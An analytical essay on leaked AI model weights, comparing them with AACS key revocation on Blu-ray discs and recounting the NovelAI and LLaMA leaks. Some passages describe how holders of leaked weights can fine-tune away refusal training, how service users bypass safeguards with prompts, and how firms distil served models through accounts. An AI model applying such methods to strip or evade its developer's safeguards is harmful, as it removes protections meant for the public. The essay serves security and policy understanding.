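# Leaked AI model weights: what developers lose and what they still control

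## What a weight leak hands over and what it leaves behind

Model weights are the learned numbers inside an AI model. Together with the architecture, which specifies how the model's parts connect, they determine what the model outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. A weight leak occurs when people outside the company that trained the model get a copy of the weights without the company's consent.

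Leaked weights are a copy of one version of the model, and the developer goes on improving its own models after the leak. Some people conclude that the developer keeps most of its control. They compare the case with AACS, the encryption system for Blu-ray discs, whose administrators could change future discs so that a leaked key no longer opened them. How well the comparison holds depends on what the copied file contains and what its holders can do with it.

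### Training a model, running it and serving it

Most current AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set these weights. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Much of this stage is fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small amount of data to change the model's behaviour or skills. Building a leading system from scratch now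 costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The finished weights are a large file. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, put the size of frontier models in the terabytes. To run the model, a computer loads the file, applies the arithmetic set by the architecture to the user's input, and produces an answer piece by piece. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

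Serving a model means running it for users, which takes hardware, software and staff. A served product usually contains more than the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many such systems also have filters, separate from the weights, that block harmful requests or answers.

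People who use a commercial model through its developer's service don't get access to the weights. They send a request through a website or an API (a way for one program to call another) and receive an answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it or close the account. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the fine-tuned model also stays on the developer's machines.

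Possession of the weights reverses all of this. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a benign example. The company, which hosts AI models for others, investigated an intrusion using GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights on purpose). It ran the model on its own infrastructure, so the attackers' data and the credentials in it never left the company. A thief running a stolen model would have the same privacy.

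### What is in the copy

A leak mainly hands over the capabilities of one version of a model, ready to use. RAND describes weights as the culmination of everything expensive in AI development: computing power, data and improvements in method. Reproducing the weights requires all of these, but using a leaked copy requires only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (pieces of words) in 2024. Someone who has the weights may be able to infer the architecture from their structure. A reader who replied to Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, pointed out that a bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a file saved as a model object in a common programming library.

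Anyone who holds leaked weights can alter the model and use it unobserved, because the developer's filters and monitoring remain on the developer's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it is copied with them, but holders can fine-tune it away. Legitimate users of open-weight models face the same gap in safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, released with the company's open-weight models in August 2025, warns that they may have to build extra safeguards themselves to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

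The copy does not include the training data, the training code or most of the algorithmic insights, which are the methods and know-how that went into building the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that an adversary who steals weights gains a capability at once, with no further research. Stolen insights don't provide a working model, but a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply them to one generation of models after another. The paper gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who obtained it before publication would have had nothing to deploy that day, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

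Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. Banerjee thinks a thief would learn little beyond the architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case the thief might get trade secrets by prompting the copy. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the secrets as well. The inventory therefore describes a leak of weights alone, which is the most favourable case for the developer.

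A weight leak also doesn't include the developer's serving system, technical support, later updates or successor models, whether those are retrained from the start or built on the earlier weights. The serving system's software is easier to replace than its hardware. OpenAI lists the publicly available programs vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp as ways to run its open-weight models on rented or privately owned chips, though a leaked model with an unusual architecture would need some adaptation first. No public program replaces the developer's stock of hardware, which matters far more to someone who hopes to serve millions of customers than to someone who wants answers for a small team.

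### Why a developer can patch a service but cannot recall a copy

When a developer finds a flaw in a model it serves, it changes the model or the filters on its own machines. The corrected version then handles every later request, and users cannot go back to the old one. Once outsiders have a copy of the weights, each holder can install or ignore a correction, and people who want the flaw will ignore it. Bengio and colleagues draw this contrast for open-weight models, whose developers cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update.

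The fullest official account of the problem comes from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, which reported in 2024 on models with widely available weights. It names three consequences of such availability:

- **Customisation.** Outsiders can adapt the model beyond anything its developer intended. They can fine-tune it, store its numbers at lower precision, remove parts of it or merge it with other models, typically with far less knowledge and computing power than training from scratch requires. They can also strip out safeguards and pass the result on.
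- **Loss of control and sight.** The developer can neither withdraw access nor moderate use. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI chose to release its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol built so that no single party controls distribution.
- **Local use.** Holders can run the model on their own or rented computers. Hospitals and banks value this for confidentiality, and it limits anyone's capacity to monitor misuse.

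NTIA was writing about deliberate release, but these consequences follow whenever copies exist, whether or not the developer intended it. NTIA also qualifies its account in the developer's favour. Very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more effective than on private machines. Developers can also lose control of models they offer as a service, since users can bypass safeguards with prompts or remove them by fine-tuning through an API. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

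How much a developer can do depends on how outsiders came by their access.

| Situation | Who holds the weights | What the developer can still do | Do outsiders get later versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public leak: weights posted without consent | Anyone who downloads them | Ask hosts to remove copies | No |
| Private theft: a thief keeps the weights secret | The thief and any buyers | Little, and it may not know of the theft | Only if the thief can get in again |
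| Open-weight release | Anyone who downloads them | Publish corrections that users may ignore | If the developer publishes them |
| Continuing access through a service | The developer and its hosting partners | Patch the model, add filters, close accounts | Yes, as the developer releases them |

A single breach can expose both credentials and model weights. In October 2026 criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a US company that provides AI infrastructure to other firms. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that they took billing information, datasets and secrets, the digital credentials that open accounts. 林 (2026) reported in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, that they also accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, and that the case has links to a trade in which criminals resell unauthorised access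 to language models. Fireworks revoked and replaced its credentials, which ends that kind of access. It cannot revoke any weights the intruders copied, though an incomplete set may be of little use.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two. Both can be true because weights can leak without a break-in.

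A developer can lose ground to rivals even if its weights are safe, because a model's abilities can also spread through access to a service. In distillation, one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. In September 2026 eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) described a warning from three US security agencies that six AI firms based in China had used the method on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Unlike someone who steals the weights, a distiller gets only an imitation of the model, but can imitate each new version as long as they keep finding working accounts.

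### The snapshot argument and its weak points

The claim that a leak leaves the developer in control of everything that comes later can be set out in steps:

1. A leak copies one version of a model.
2. Nothing the developer does afterwards reaches the copy, so its holders get no updates, support or successor models.
3. The copy lacks most of what its holders would need to build a successor themselves: training data, training code and algorithmic insights.
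4. Outsiders therefore cannot improve the copy as fast as the developer improves its own models.
5. What a model is worth to its holders, for profit or for harm, depends on how it compares with the best models of the day.
6. So the leak costs the developer one version for a limited time, and the developer keeps control of what follows.

Banerjee comes close to this position in a short post, which Banerjee describes as hastily written. Banerjee argues that a state that stole a model could not make money by serving it, because the state lacks the developer's chips and economies of scale. Even if the stolen model were new and unreleased, the developer could respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief on price. The weights also wouldn't sell for much to other buyers if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. But Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model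 that speeds up AI research. If such a model made its developer's researchers five times as productive, a thief could use it the same way and overtake the developer.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to true by definition, and the inventory mostly supports step 3. But the conclusion conflates three things that a developer might still control. One is the leaked copy. The snapshot argument gives no reason to think the developer still controls it, and after a public leak the developer has no technical means of getting it back.

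The developer's later models are the clearest example of what a leak leaves behind, since it gives nobody access to them. The leak may still make them easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can study open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. A leaked model is likely to resemble its successors more closely than another developer's model would.

The last is the developer's lead over others, which can shrink even if its later models stay secure. A rival that was a year behind and obtains today's best model catches up in what it can use but not in what it can build. How much it gains depends on what it already had. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so a leak then would have given most outsiders an ability some months before they could expect to download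 it anyway. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, goes further and expects protecting weights to become less important, as happened with attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music. Those precedents support the view that copies spread, but they give a developer no reason to think that the copies stop working.

One objection to the snapshot argument, specifically to step 4, is that outsiders can develop the copy further. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers keep large models current without repeating pre-training by fine-tuning them continually and connecting them to databases of recent facts. Holders of the weights can do both. They can also attempt continued pretraining (further training on a large body of general data), which costs much more than fine-tuning, or distil a newer served model into the old one. Recent gains in ability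 have come increasingly from work after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that cheap methods of this sort could let small teams amplify base models that are already public. However, the best of those methods may be among the secrets that did not leak, and some need a great deal of computing power. The strength of the objection depends on how much of a developer's progress outsiders can repeat on old weights.

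The other objection is that step 5 fails for some harms, because a dangerous ability remains dangerous after a better model appears. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon can still do so after its developer releases a better one, and the novice does not need the best model on the market. This worry has some basis, since Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with such weapons. A leak would release those models without the safeguards that sit outside the weights. Step 5 looks sounder for other harms. In computer security, defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an old model would have found, provided they get to them before attackers do. A leak also adds little danger where an existing open-weight model already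 gives the same dangerous help, however long the leaked copy lasts.

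## How AACS revoked leaked keys and how long each revocation lasted

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS) protected films on Blu-ray and its defunct rival, HD DVD. It can revoke leaked keys so that they don't work on future discs, and people who compare a weight leak with AACS are thinking of this ability. Eight companies, including Intel, Sony and Disney, published the specification, and a body called AACS LA licenses it and issues the keys.

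The encryption on ordinary DVDs had no way to revoke keys, and programmers broke it permanently in 1999. The designers of AACS assumed that players would leak keys again. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) lists the ability to revoke individual devices' keys among the system's basic requirements. When keys did leak, Schneier (2007) told readers of *More AACS Cracking* to watch how well HD DVD and Blu-ray recovered for future films.

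### From a player's keys to the film

A player has no ready-made key to any film. It works the key out from its own secret keys and from data on the disc. The specification for films sold on disc, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), sets out the steps:

1. AACS LA supplies 253 secret device keys for each player, and the manufacturer builds them in. Some players have a set of their own and others share one.
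2. Every disc carries a Media Key Block, a file that AACS LA generates and the disc factory copies onto the disc. The player searches the block for an entry that applies to it. From one of its device keys it then derives the processing key that fits this entry.
3. The entry holds the media key in encrypted form, and the player decrypts it with the processing key. All unrevoked players arrive at the same media key, whichever entry they used.
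4. The player combines the media key with the Volume ID, a number that sits on the disc where home recorders cannot write it. The result is the volume key. Because of this step, copying a disc's files bit by bit does not produce a working disc.
5. The volume key decrypts the title key, a random number that the factory chose for that film. The title key decrypts the film itself.

How much a leaked key helps an attacker depends on its place in this chain. A title key opens one film, while a player's device keys open every disc that the player can play, including future discs, unless AACS LA revokes the keys. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) explained this difference on its blog, where the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman followed AACS through the first half of 2007.

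### How a new block shuts out one player

A disc player might never go online, so AACS LA could not send it new keys. An offline player can use only the keys it left the factory with and whatever is on the disc in its tray, so the disc has to carry the revocation. Encrypting the media key separately for each player still in good standing would take billions of entries. AACS uses a much more compact method, the subset-difference tree, which Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001 in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*.

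A system with eight players is enough to show how it works. Suppose someone has extracted the keys of player 3. The authority has arranged the players along the bottom of a tree. The top of the tree represents the whole group, which splits into two halves (players 1–4 and 5–8), then into four pairs, then into single players. The authority picks a secret number for the top and uses it to calculate a number for each half, then uses those to calculate a number for each pair, and so on down to the single players. The calculation runs only one way, so someone who has the number for a pair can work out the numbers for both its players, but not the number for the half above.

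Each player receives the numbers of the branches it does not belong to, but never its own number or that of any group containing it.

| Player | Numbers it holds | How it gets the number for player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half 5–8, pair 3–4, player 2 | Calculates it from pair 3–4 |
| 3 | Half 5–8, pair 1–2, player 4 | Cannot get it |
| 4 | Half 5–8, pair 1–2, player 3 | Already holds it |
| 6 | Half 1–4, pair 7–8, player 5 | Calculates it from half 1–4, by way of pair 3–4 |

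To revoke player 3, the authority chooses a new media key and encrypts it once, with a processing key derived from player 3's number. The new block contains only this encrypted key. The other seven players can decrypt it, but player 3 cannot, because it would need its own number, which it does not have. Anyone who copied player 3's keys cannot decrypt it either.

Revoking more players takes more entries. If players 2 and 3 have both leaked, the authority needs one entry for players 5–8, one for player 1 and one for player 4. To make such entries possible, each half and each pair also has its own set of numbers. A player holds three numbers for the whole tree, two for its half, one for its pair and one key for use when nobody is revoked, for a total of seven. Naor and colleagues show that revoking r players out of N takes at most 2r − 1 entries, and that each player must store ½(log₂N)² +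 ½log₂N + 1 keys. With eight players, log₂N is 3, so the formula also gives seven.

The real tree has room for about two billion players. According to Financial Cryptography's *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'* (2007), AACS applies the method only to the lowest 22 of its 31 levels, so in effect there are 512 separate trees. A depth of 22 gives the 253 device keys in the specification. AACS doesn't need the extra key because it leaves one position in each tree unassigned and treats it as revoked from the start. According to AACS LA, each revoked player takes an average of 1.28 entries. Capacity was never the weak point of AACS, since Naor and colleagues calculated that 3 megabytes of disc space could hold about 250,000 revocations, against 10,000 with an earlier scheme.

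AACS LA can stop leaked keys from opening new discs by giving those discs a new block, but discs already pressed keep the old block, and the leaked keys still open its entries. Halderman made this point in Princeton CITP's *AACS* series before AACS LA had revoked anything.

### The first revocation

Cracks for individual discs appeared in December 2006. A programmer known as Muslix64 wrote BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted a film if the user supplied the right key. People found these keys by inspecting the memory of their own PCs while a film played, since a software player has to keep its keys in memory. By January 2007 a website was collecting title keys.

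In February a member of the video forum Doom9, under the name Arnezami, published a processing key that worked on every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on sale. All the discs released so far listed the same 512 processing keys, and any one of them was enough to open a disc. The leak could have been more limited, because each processing key is available to only a fraction of players and AACS LA can use different keys on different discs. Felten wrote in the Princeton CITP series that AACS LA could easily have varied the keys, and that it was a mystery why it had not. Users of the leaked key still needed each disc's Volume ID. Finney reported that people obtained these by listening in on the cable between a disc drive and a PC, or by altering the drive's built-in software.

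AACS LA responded in April with a notice to consumers, announcing that it had expired the keys of certain PC programs. It told users of those programs to install an online update, without which new discs would not play. The attackers had not hidden which programs they were using, so AACS LA knew what to revoke. Stand-alone players from Toshiba and Sony were unaffected. Fox News quoted AACS LA's chairman, Michael Ayers, as saying that he fully expected further attacks and that AACS LA could deal with them the same way, by replacing the compromised keys.

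The first discs with the new block were due on 22 May 2007, three months after the first player key had leaked. Most of the delay came from the time manufacturers needed to fix their players. Richard Doherty of Microsoft, who worked with AACS LA, said in an interview reposted by DVDBack23 (2007) in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* that the authority could technically revoke a key overnight. However, its licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days to repair their product and get the repair to customers. All copies of a software player apparently shared one set of keys, so revoking them without that delay would have locked out every paying user. Felten gave another reason in Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007). Issuing new keys is quick, but attackers could repeat their attack if the software around the keys stayed the same, so manufacturers had to restructure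 their programs, which takes months.

Customers who got the new discs a few days early confirmed that the old keys no longer opened them. Then on 17 May, five days before the official release, a company in Antigua called SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle the new discs. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), a post by Halderman, explains that SlySoft had apparently already extracted a key from a different player and held it back until AACS LA had revoked all the others.

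Halderman expected AACS LA to identify the player SlySoft had cracked and revoke that one too. This would take another 90 days, during which every disc in the shops could be copied. Even if AACS LA renegotiated the notice period, mastering and shipping the discs would still take several weeks. An attacker with a few spare keys could replace a revoked one the same day. On 23 May someone posted a processing key for the new block in the comments of the Princeton blog, so people could also open the discs without buying SlySoft's program.

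### How long later blocks lasted

AACS LA went on issuing new blocks, and hobbyists recorded when each one appeared and when somebody got past it. Their records give these dates for the first few years:

| Version of the block | First discs | First reported circumvention | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | About ten months |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | Failed five days before release |
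| 4 | Not recorded | 30 October 2007 | Unknown |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | Five days |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | Failed on the day of release |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About six and a half months |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | About six months |

The table has large gaps. AACS LA seems never to have used versions 2, 5 and 6, and nobody recorded when version 10 came out. The table has no entries for versions 13 to 64. Hobbyists noted approximate release dates for some later versions, up to version 78 in August 2022, but not whether anyone circumvented them.

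The dates also measure different things. Those for versions 3, 7 and 8 are when SlySoft's commercial program could handle the new discs, while those for versions 9 and 12 are when people announced keys and methods publicly on Doom9. SlySoft may well have opened version 9 and 12 discs months earlier. In 2007 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in slides for a congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, that SlySoft was breaking blocks faster than AACS LA could update them. The ten months for version 1 is also generous, since Muslix64's program was already decrypting individual discs two months before Arnezami's key appeared.

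How well revocation worked therefore depended on who was trying to copy the film. People who paid for SlySoft's program waited at most five days for it to handle a new block, at least for the three blocks where that date is on record. Those who relied on free, public keys may have waited half a year, a long time in the sales life of a film. AACS LA was still issuing blocks 15 years after its first revocation, so it apparently found them useful, though it may just have been following the routine its licences required.

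### A model of the contest, and what it gives for AI

In January 2007, before AACS LA had revoked anything, Felten modeled how such a contest should go. His model, in the Princeton CITP series, measures the revenue that the protection adds, which is what a studio would earn if nobody could defeat AACS minus what it would earn if AACS had no effect. Felten asked what share of this added revenue the studios would keep.

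In the model, studios release discs at a steady rate. The value of protecting each disc is highest on the day of release and decays exponentially with a time constant of L days, so about 37% is left after L days. A single attacker cracks a new player every C days on average, at random times. With a cracked player, the attacker can wipe out the remaining value of every disc already on sale. The attack reveals which player was cracked, and the authority revokes it, so discs released afterwards are safe until the attacker cracks another.

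The attacker's best strategy in this game is to sit on a newly cracked player until enough new discs have come out since the last revocation, and then to use it on all of them. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep roughly

C / (C + L)

of the value of protection. This is easy to check for a simpler attacker who uses every cracked player at once. A disc keeps earning until the next crack, which comes after some waiting time T. By then the studio has collected 1 − e^(−T/L) of the disc's value. T is random with an average of C, and under Felten's assumptions e^(−T/L) averages L/(C + L). The studio is left with C/(C + L).

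Felten had no data for C or L, but he guessed that C would be measured in weeks and L in months, which he called bad news for AACS. If C is 14 days and L is 90, the studios keep 14/104, or about 13%. A reader of the post pointed out that no film on the DVD sales chart at the time had been there for more than five weeks, which suggested an L of two or three weeks. With an L of 21 days and the same C, the studios would keep 40%.

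The outcome in May was worse for the studios than either figure. The day SlySoft's update appeared, Markowitz (2007), in *Latest AACS key cracked a week before release*, asked what happens to Felten's model when C drops below zero. C is the time needed to crack a player, so it cannot be negative, but SlySoft had already spent that time and was holding the result in reserve. Felten's model allows for attackers who stockpile keys, but the reply to a reader's question in January was that the best strategy would rarely involve stockpiling. While a stockpile lasts, new discs have no protected period, so the formula overestimates their protection.

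The same formula can illustrate the case of AI models. Let L be the time constant with which exclusive possession of a model loses its value, and C the average time between leaks. Suppose L is six months, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic.

| Case | C | L | Share of the value of protection kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discs, on Felten's rough guess | 14 days | 90 days | 13% |
| Discs with a shorter sales life | 14 days | 21 days | 40% |
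| AI models, one leak every two years | 24 months | 6 months | 80% |
| AI models, one leak every three months | 3 months | 6 months | 33% |

On these numbers, a developer that leaks occasionally keeps most of the value of secrecy, while one that leaks four times a year loses most of it. This agrees with the snapshot argument but adds a condition the argument tends to leave out, that leaks must be rare compared with how quickly models lose value.

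The percentages themselves are not very reliable, because several of Felten's assumptions do not hold for models. The most important is that the attacker has to start again after each revocation, since a cracked player becomes useless for new discs. A model developer gets that fresh start only if it discovers the theft and closes the hole the weights left through. A thief who still has access can take each new model as it arrives, and against that thief the developer keeps nothing, however rarely anyone else breaks in. Felten could also treat cracks as random events because there would be many of them. Too few leading models have leaked to estimate an average, and a state that wants a particular model does not attack at random.

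Felten also assumed that a crack destroys all of a disc's remaining value. Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objected that revenue does not normally stop when someone announces a crack, and gave DVDs as an example. The objection is stronger for models. A pirated film fully replaces the disc, but anyone holding leaked weights still needs hardware and staff to run them, and many customers will keep paying the developer to do that. A leak also usually exposes only one version of a model, while a processing key let people decrypt a studio's entire back catalogue. The formula therefore understates what a developer would keep.

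It overstates the developer's position in other ways. A film loses value because most of the people who want it have bought it, which a pirate can't change by altering the film, whereas a model loses value because better models come out. L therefore depends on how fast the developer and its rivals improve their models. If outsiders improve the leaked copy, it loses value more slowly. The formula also counts only money, so a developer could keep 80% of the value of protection while the public bore most of the harm.

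Felten assumes that the attacker wants to cost the studios as much as possible, which is questionable even for discs. Klimov (2007), in *AACS and Processing Key*, thought it more likely that attackers wanted to be first to solve the puzzle, in which case they would publish keys as fast as they could. SlySoft had a different motive because it had customers to keep. The motives of people who might take model weights are at least as varied. A hobbyist who posts them online for credit and an intelligence service that hides them for years would give very different values of C and do different kinds of damage.

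### Why revoking a key could backfire

AACS LA could not revoke a key without knowing which player it came from. A published processing key narrowed the source only to one of the 512 trees, or about 0.2% of possible players. If attackers kept their keys secret and offered to decrypt discs over the internet, AACS LA could use the service to trace the player. It would submit a fake disc header that only half of all players could open, see whether the service succeeded, and repeat the test on the half that remained. Around 31 rounds would single out one player in two billion. Readers of the blog quickly thought of defences for the attackers, such as refusing any header that did not come from a disc in the shops.

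Even when AACS LA knew which player had leaked, revoking it was not always the best choice. The Princeton CITP series described an attacker who has cracked one player and posts title keys for a few films each week, but keeps the player's device keys secret to avoid revocation. If AACS LA revokes the device keys, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep them secret, and publishing them would permanently open every disc released up to that point. If AACS LA does nothing, the attacker goes on releasing title keys for a few films at a time and the rest stay protected. AACS LA therefore has to weigh protecting new discs against exposing old ones. An attacker who understands this will post title keys just slowly enough that revocation would do AACS LA more harm than good.

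One reader replied that most of a film's revenue comes in the first days and weeks, so the old discs would not be worth much and AACS LA should revoke anyway. That seems right for older films, but less so when a big release has just reached the shops. The dilemma did not arise in the spring of 2007, because Arnezami's key was already public and AACS LA had nothing to lose by revoking it. Another reader suggested that the operator of a decryption service could use the dilemma as a deliberate threat. The operator would wait a month or two before decrypting any new film, leaving the studios their best-selling weeks, and would promise to publish the keys if AACS LA revoked them.

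Stolen weights present a similar problem, although there is no key to revoke. A thief who keeps a model private does so because it is worth more that way. If the developer undercuts the thief on price, as Banerjee suggested, the stolen model loses its commercial value and the thief loses the main reason not to post it. The developer would protect its income but risk turning a private theft into a public leak, giving the weights to people who could not have stolen them. There is little experience to check this against. A state would also have other reasons to keep stolen weights private, such as hiding how it got in.

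### Where the comparison with leaked weights breaks down

AACS separated keys from films, so a leaked device key was valuable because it could decrypt films its holder did not yet have. With a leaked model, the weights themselves are what is valuable. The nearest equivalent is a decrypted film on a file-sharing network, which AACS revocation could not affect because it only blocked keys on later discs.

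Leaked keys endangered future discs because AACS LA had put those keys in every player sold, so that the players could open films not yet made. Revocation withdrew that access. Developers have no such access to revoke, because the weights of one model do not unlock the next. They keep control of a later model because nobody outside has been given it.

This puts developers in a better position than AACS LA. To keep a new model from people who hold an old one, developers do not have to find out which copy leaked, give manufacturers 90 days' notice or stay ahead of a company like SlySoft. The security of successor models depends on whether someone can break in and copy them, so neither the poor record of AACS blocks nor the elegance of the subset-difference tree is evidence of how secure they are.

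The AACS analogy also wrongly suggests that a leaked model stays as it was when it leaked. Someone who cracked a disc from 2006 could watch and copy the film but couldn't turn it into a film from 2008. Holders of leaked weights can keep developing the model, so a year later they may have something better than what leaked.

A closer counterpart to revocation is replacing stolen credentials after a breach. Doherty compared a leaked AACS key to a house key left in the street, since there is nothing wrong with the lock and the owner can change it. A developer can likewise replace a stolen password or access token for its servers. Like a device key, a stolen credential gives access to material that its holder has not yet taken, including models that the developer has not yet built. Cancelling it, as Fireworks AI did after its breach, ends that access but does not affect copies already made, just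 as a revoked device key still opens older discs.

A developer can cancel a credential far faster than AACS LA could revoke a key, because it controls the systems that check the credential and doesn't have to press new discs. But an intruder who has been inside a network for some time may have a spare credential, as SlySoft had a spare key, or another way in, and will not use it until the first credential stops working. A developer that replaces only the credentials it knows were stolen, as AACS LA did with keys in May 2007, may therefore leave the intruder with access.

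Felten's model also fits access better than it fits weights. Distillers need accounts with the developer. When the developer closes an account, the distiller loses access to later models until it opens another, so each round starts afresh, as Felten's model requires. C is the time needed to get a working account, which may be very short. Closing the account does not remove what the distiller's model has already learned.

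## What happened to models that leaked

People have publicly shared complete model weights without the developer's permission at least three times, with models from the image service NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral AI in 2024. A leak captures a developer's work only up to that point, and all three developers later released better models. But outsiders also kept developing the leaked copies.

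### NovelAI's image models (2022)

NovelAI sells subscriptions for writing stories and generating pictures with AI. Its owner, the US company Anlatan, launched a model for anime-style pictures at the start of October 2022. NovelAI later explained on Hugging Face that the company had made the model by further training Stable Diffusion 1.4, a free image model, on its own dataset.

Within days, intruders broke into Anlatan's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and into other company repositories. The files soon appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Anlatan dated the breach to 6 October and told users that it had exposed proprietary software and source code. Its takedown notices that November made clear that the model had been stolen too. In one, Anlatan complained to GitHub that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, along with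 the company's backend software, called hydra. This was worse than a leak of weights alone, because people who obtained the files also got code that Anlatan had used to develop and serve the model.

Stable Diffusion already had many hobbyist developers, who had trained versions of their own. They built on the leaked model largely by merging, which combines models without any training. A merging program takes two models with the same architecture and averages each pair of corresponding weights:

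merged weight = (1 − a) × weight in model A + a × weight in model B

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of model B goes into the mix. Another recipe takes the difference between NovelAI's weights and those of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and adds it to model A, which transfers roughly the changes Anlatan's training made. Merging works because the models all descend from the same starting weights, and it takes minutes on a home computer.

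The best-known model of this kind was Anything V3, which appeared in November 2022. Users widely believed it contained NovelAI's weights. A post on its Hugging Face page, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, accuses it of copyright infringement and reproduces a notice that Anlatan sent to Google on 12 November. That notice is weak evidence about Anything V3 because it concerned an online notebook that let people download NovelAI's original files.

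Before long, some hobbyists could not tell whether their own models contained the leaked weights. In a Hugging Face thread, *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked model asked the maker of another anime model about it. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but could be somewhere in the merge, and that they had forgotten which models they had used. Another hobbyist started from a version of Anything V3 with most of NovelAI's contribution removed, then merged in at least six other components and could no longer name two of them. Anlatan could ask a site to delete a file with NovelAI's name on it, but it was unlikely to find every model that contained a fraction of its weights.

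NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes the successors Anlatan built in the meantime. Version 2 used the same technology as the leaked model, with better training and about two and a half times as many pixels per image. Version 3 started from SDXL, a newer public model from the makers of Stable Diffusion. With version 4, Anlatan stopped building on public models and trained its own from scratch. The current version 5 is twice the size of its predecessor and took 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips.

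The company also published the weights of its retired models, including the one that had leaked, for research and personal use. The leaked model probably had little commercial value by then, since the company had once tried to suppress the file and was now giving it away.

NovelAI is the best example in favour of the snapshot argument, although its developer, Anlatan, took time to regain its lead. Version 3 came out on 15 November 2023, 13 months after the breach, according to an anonymous user guide called *NovelAI Diffusion V3*. One question in the guide is why the new model was so much better than the ones people could run at home. For most of those 13 months, NovelAI's subscribers had a free alternative partly made from NovelAI's own work. Nobody has published an estimate of what this cost Anlatan. Hobbyists could also download SDXL and build on it, so version 3's head start depended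 more on Anlatan's data and skill than on exclusive technology. Version 4 was harder to match because few hobbyists can pay to train a large image model from scratch.

### LLaMA (2023)

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. Researchers could apply for a copy through an online form. About a week after applications opened, a user called llamanon posted a torrent of the smallest and largest models on 4chan's technology board. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*, the post appeared in a long-running discussion where people tested chatbots for role-play. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to LLaMA's GitHub page, next to the application form, to "save bandwidth". Another proposal linked to a different set of weights.

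Meta was already sending the files to approved applicants, so one of them, or someone they knew, could leak the files without a break-in. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness well. It kept granting access to researchers and sent takedown notices to sites that hosted or linked to the weights.

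Outside developers built on LLaMA very quickly. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which let people run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop by storing the weights at lower precision. Meta had trained LLaMA only to continue text, so it was not yet a chatbot. On 13 March a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The group trained it on 52,000 examples generated by one of OpenAI's models and spent less than $600 in total.

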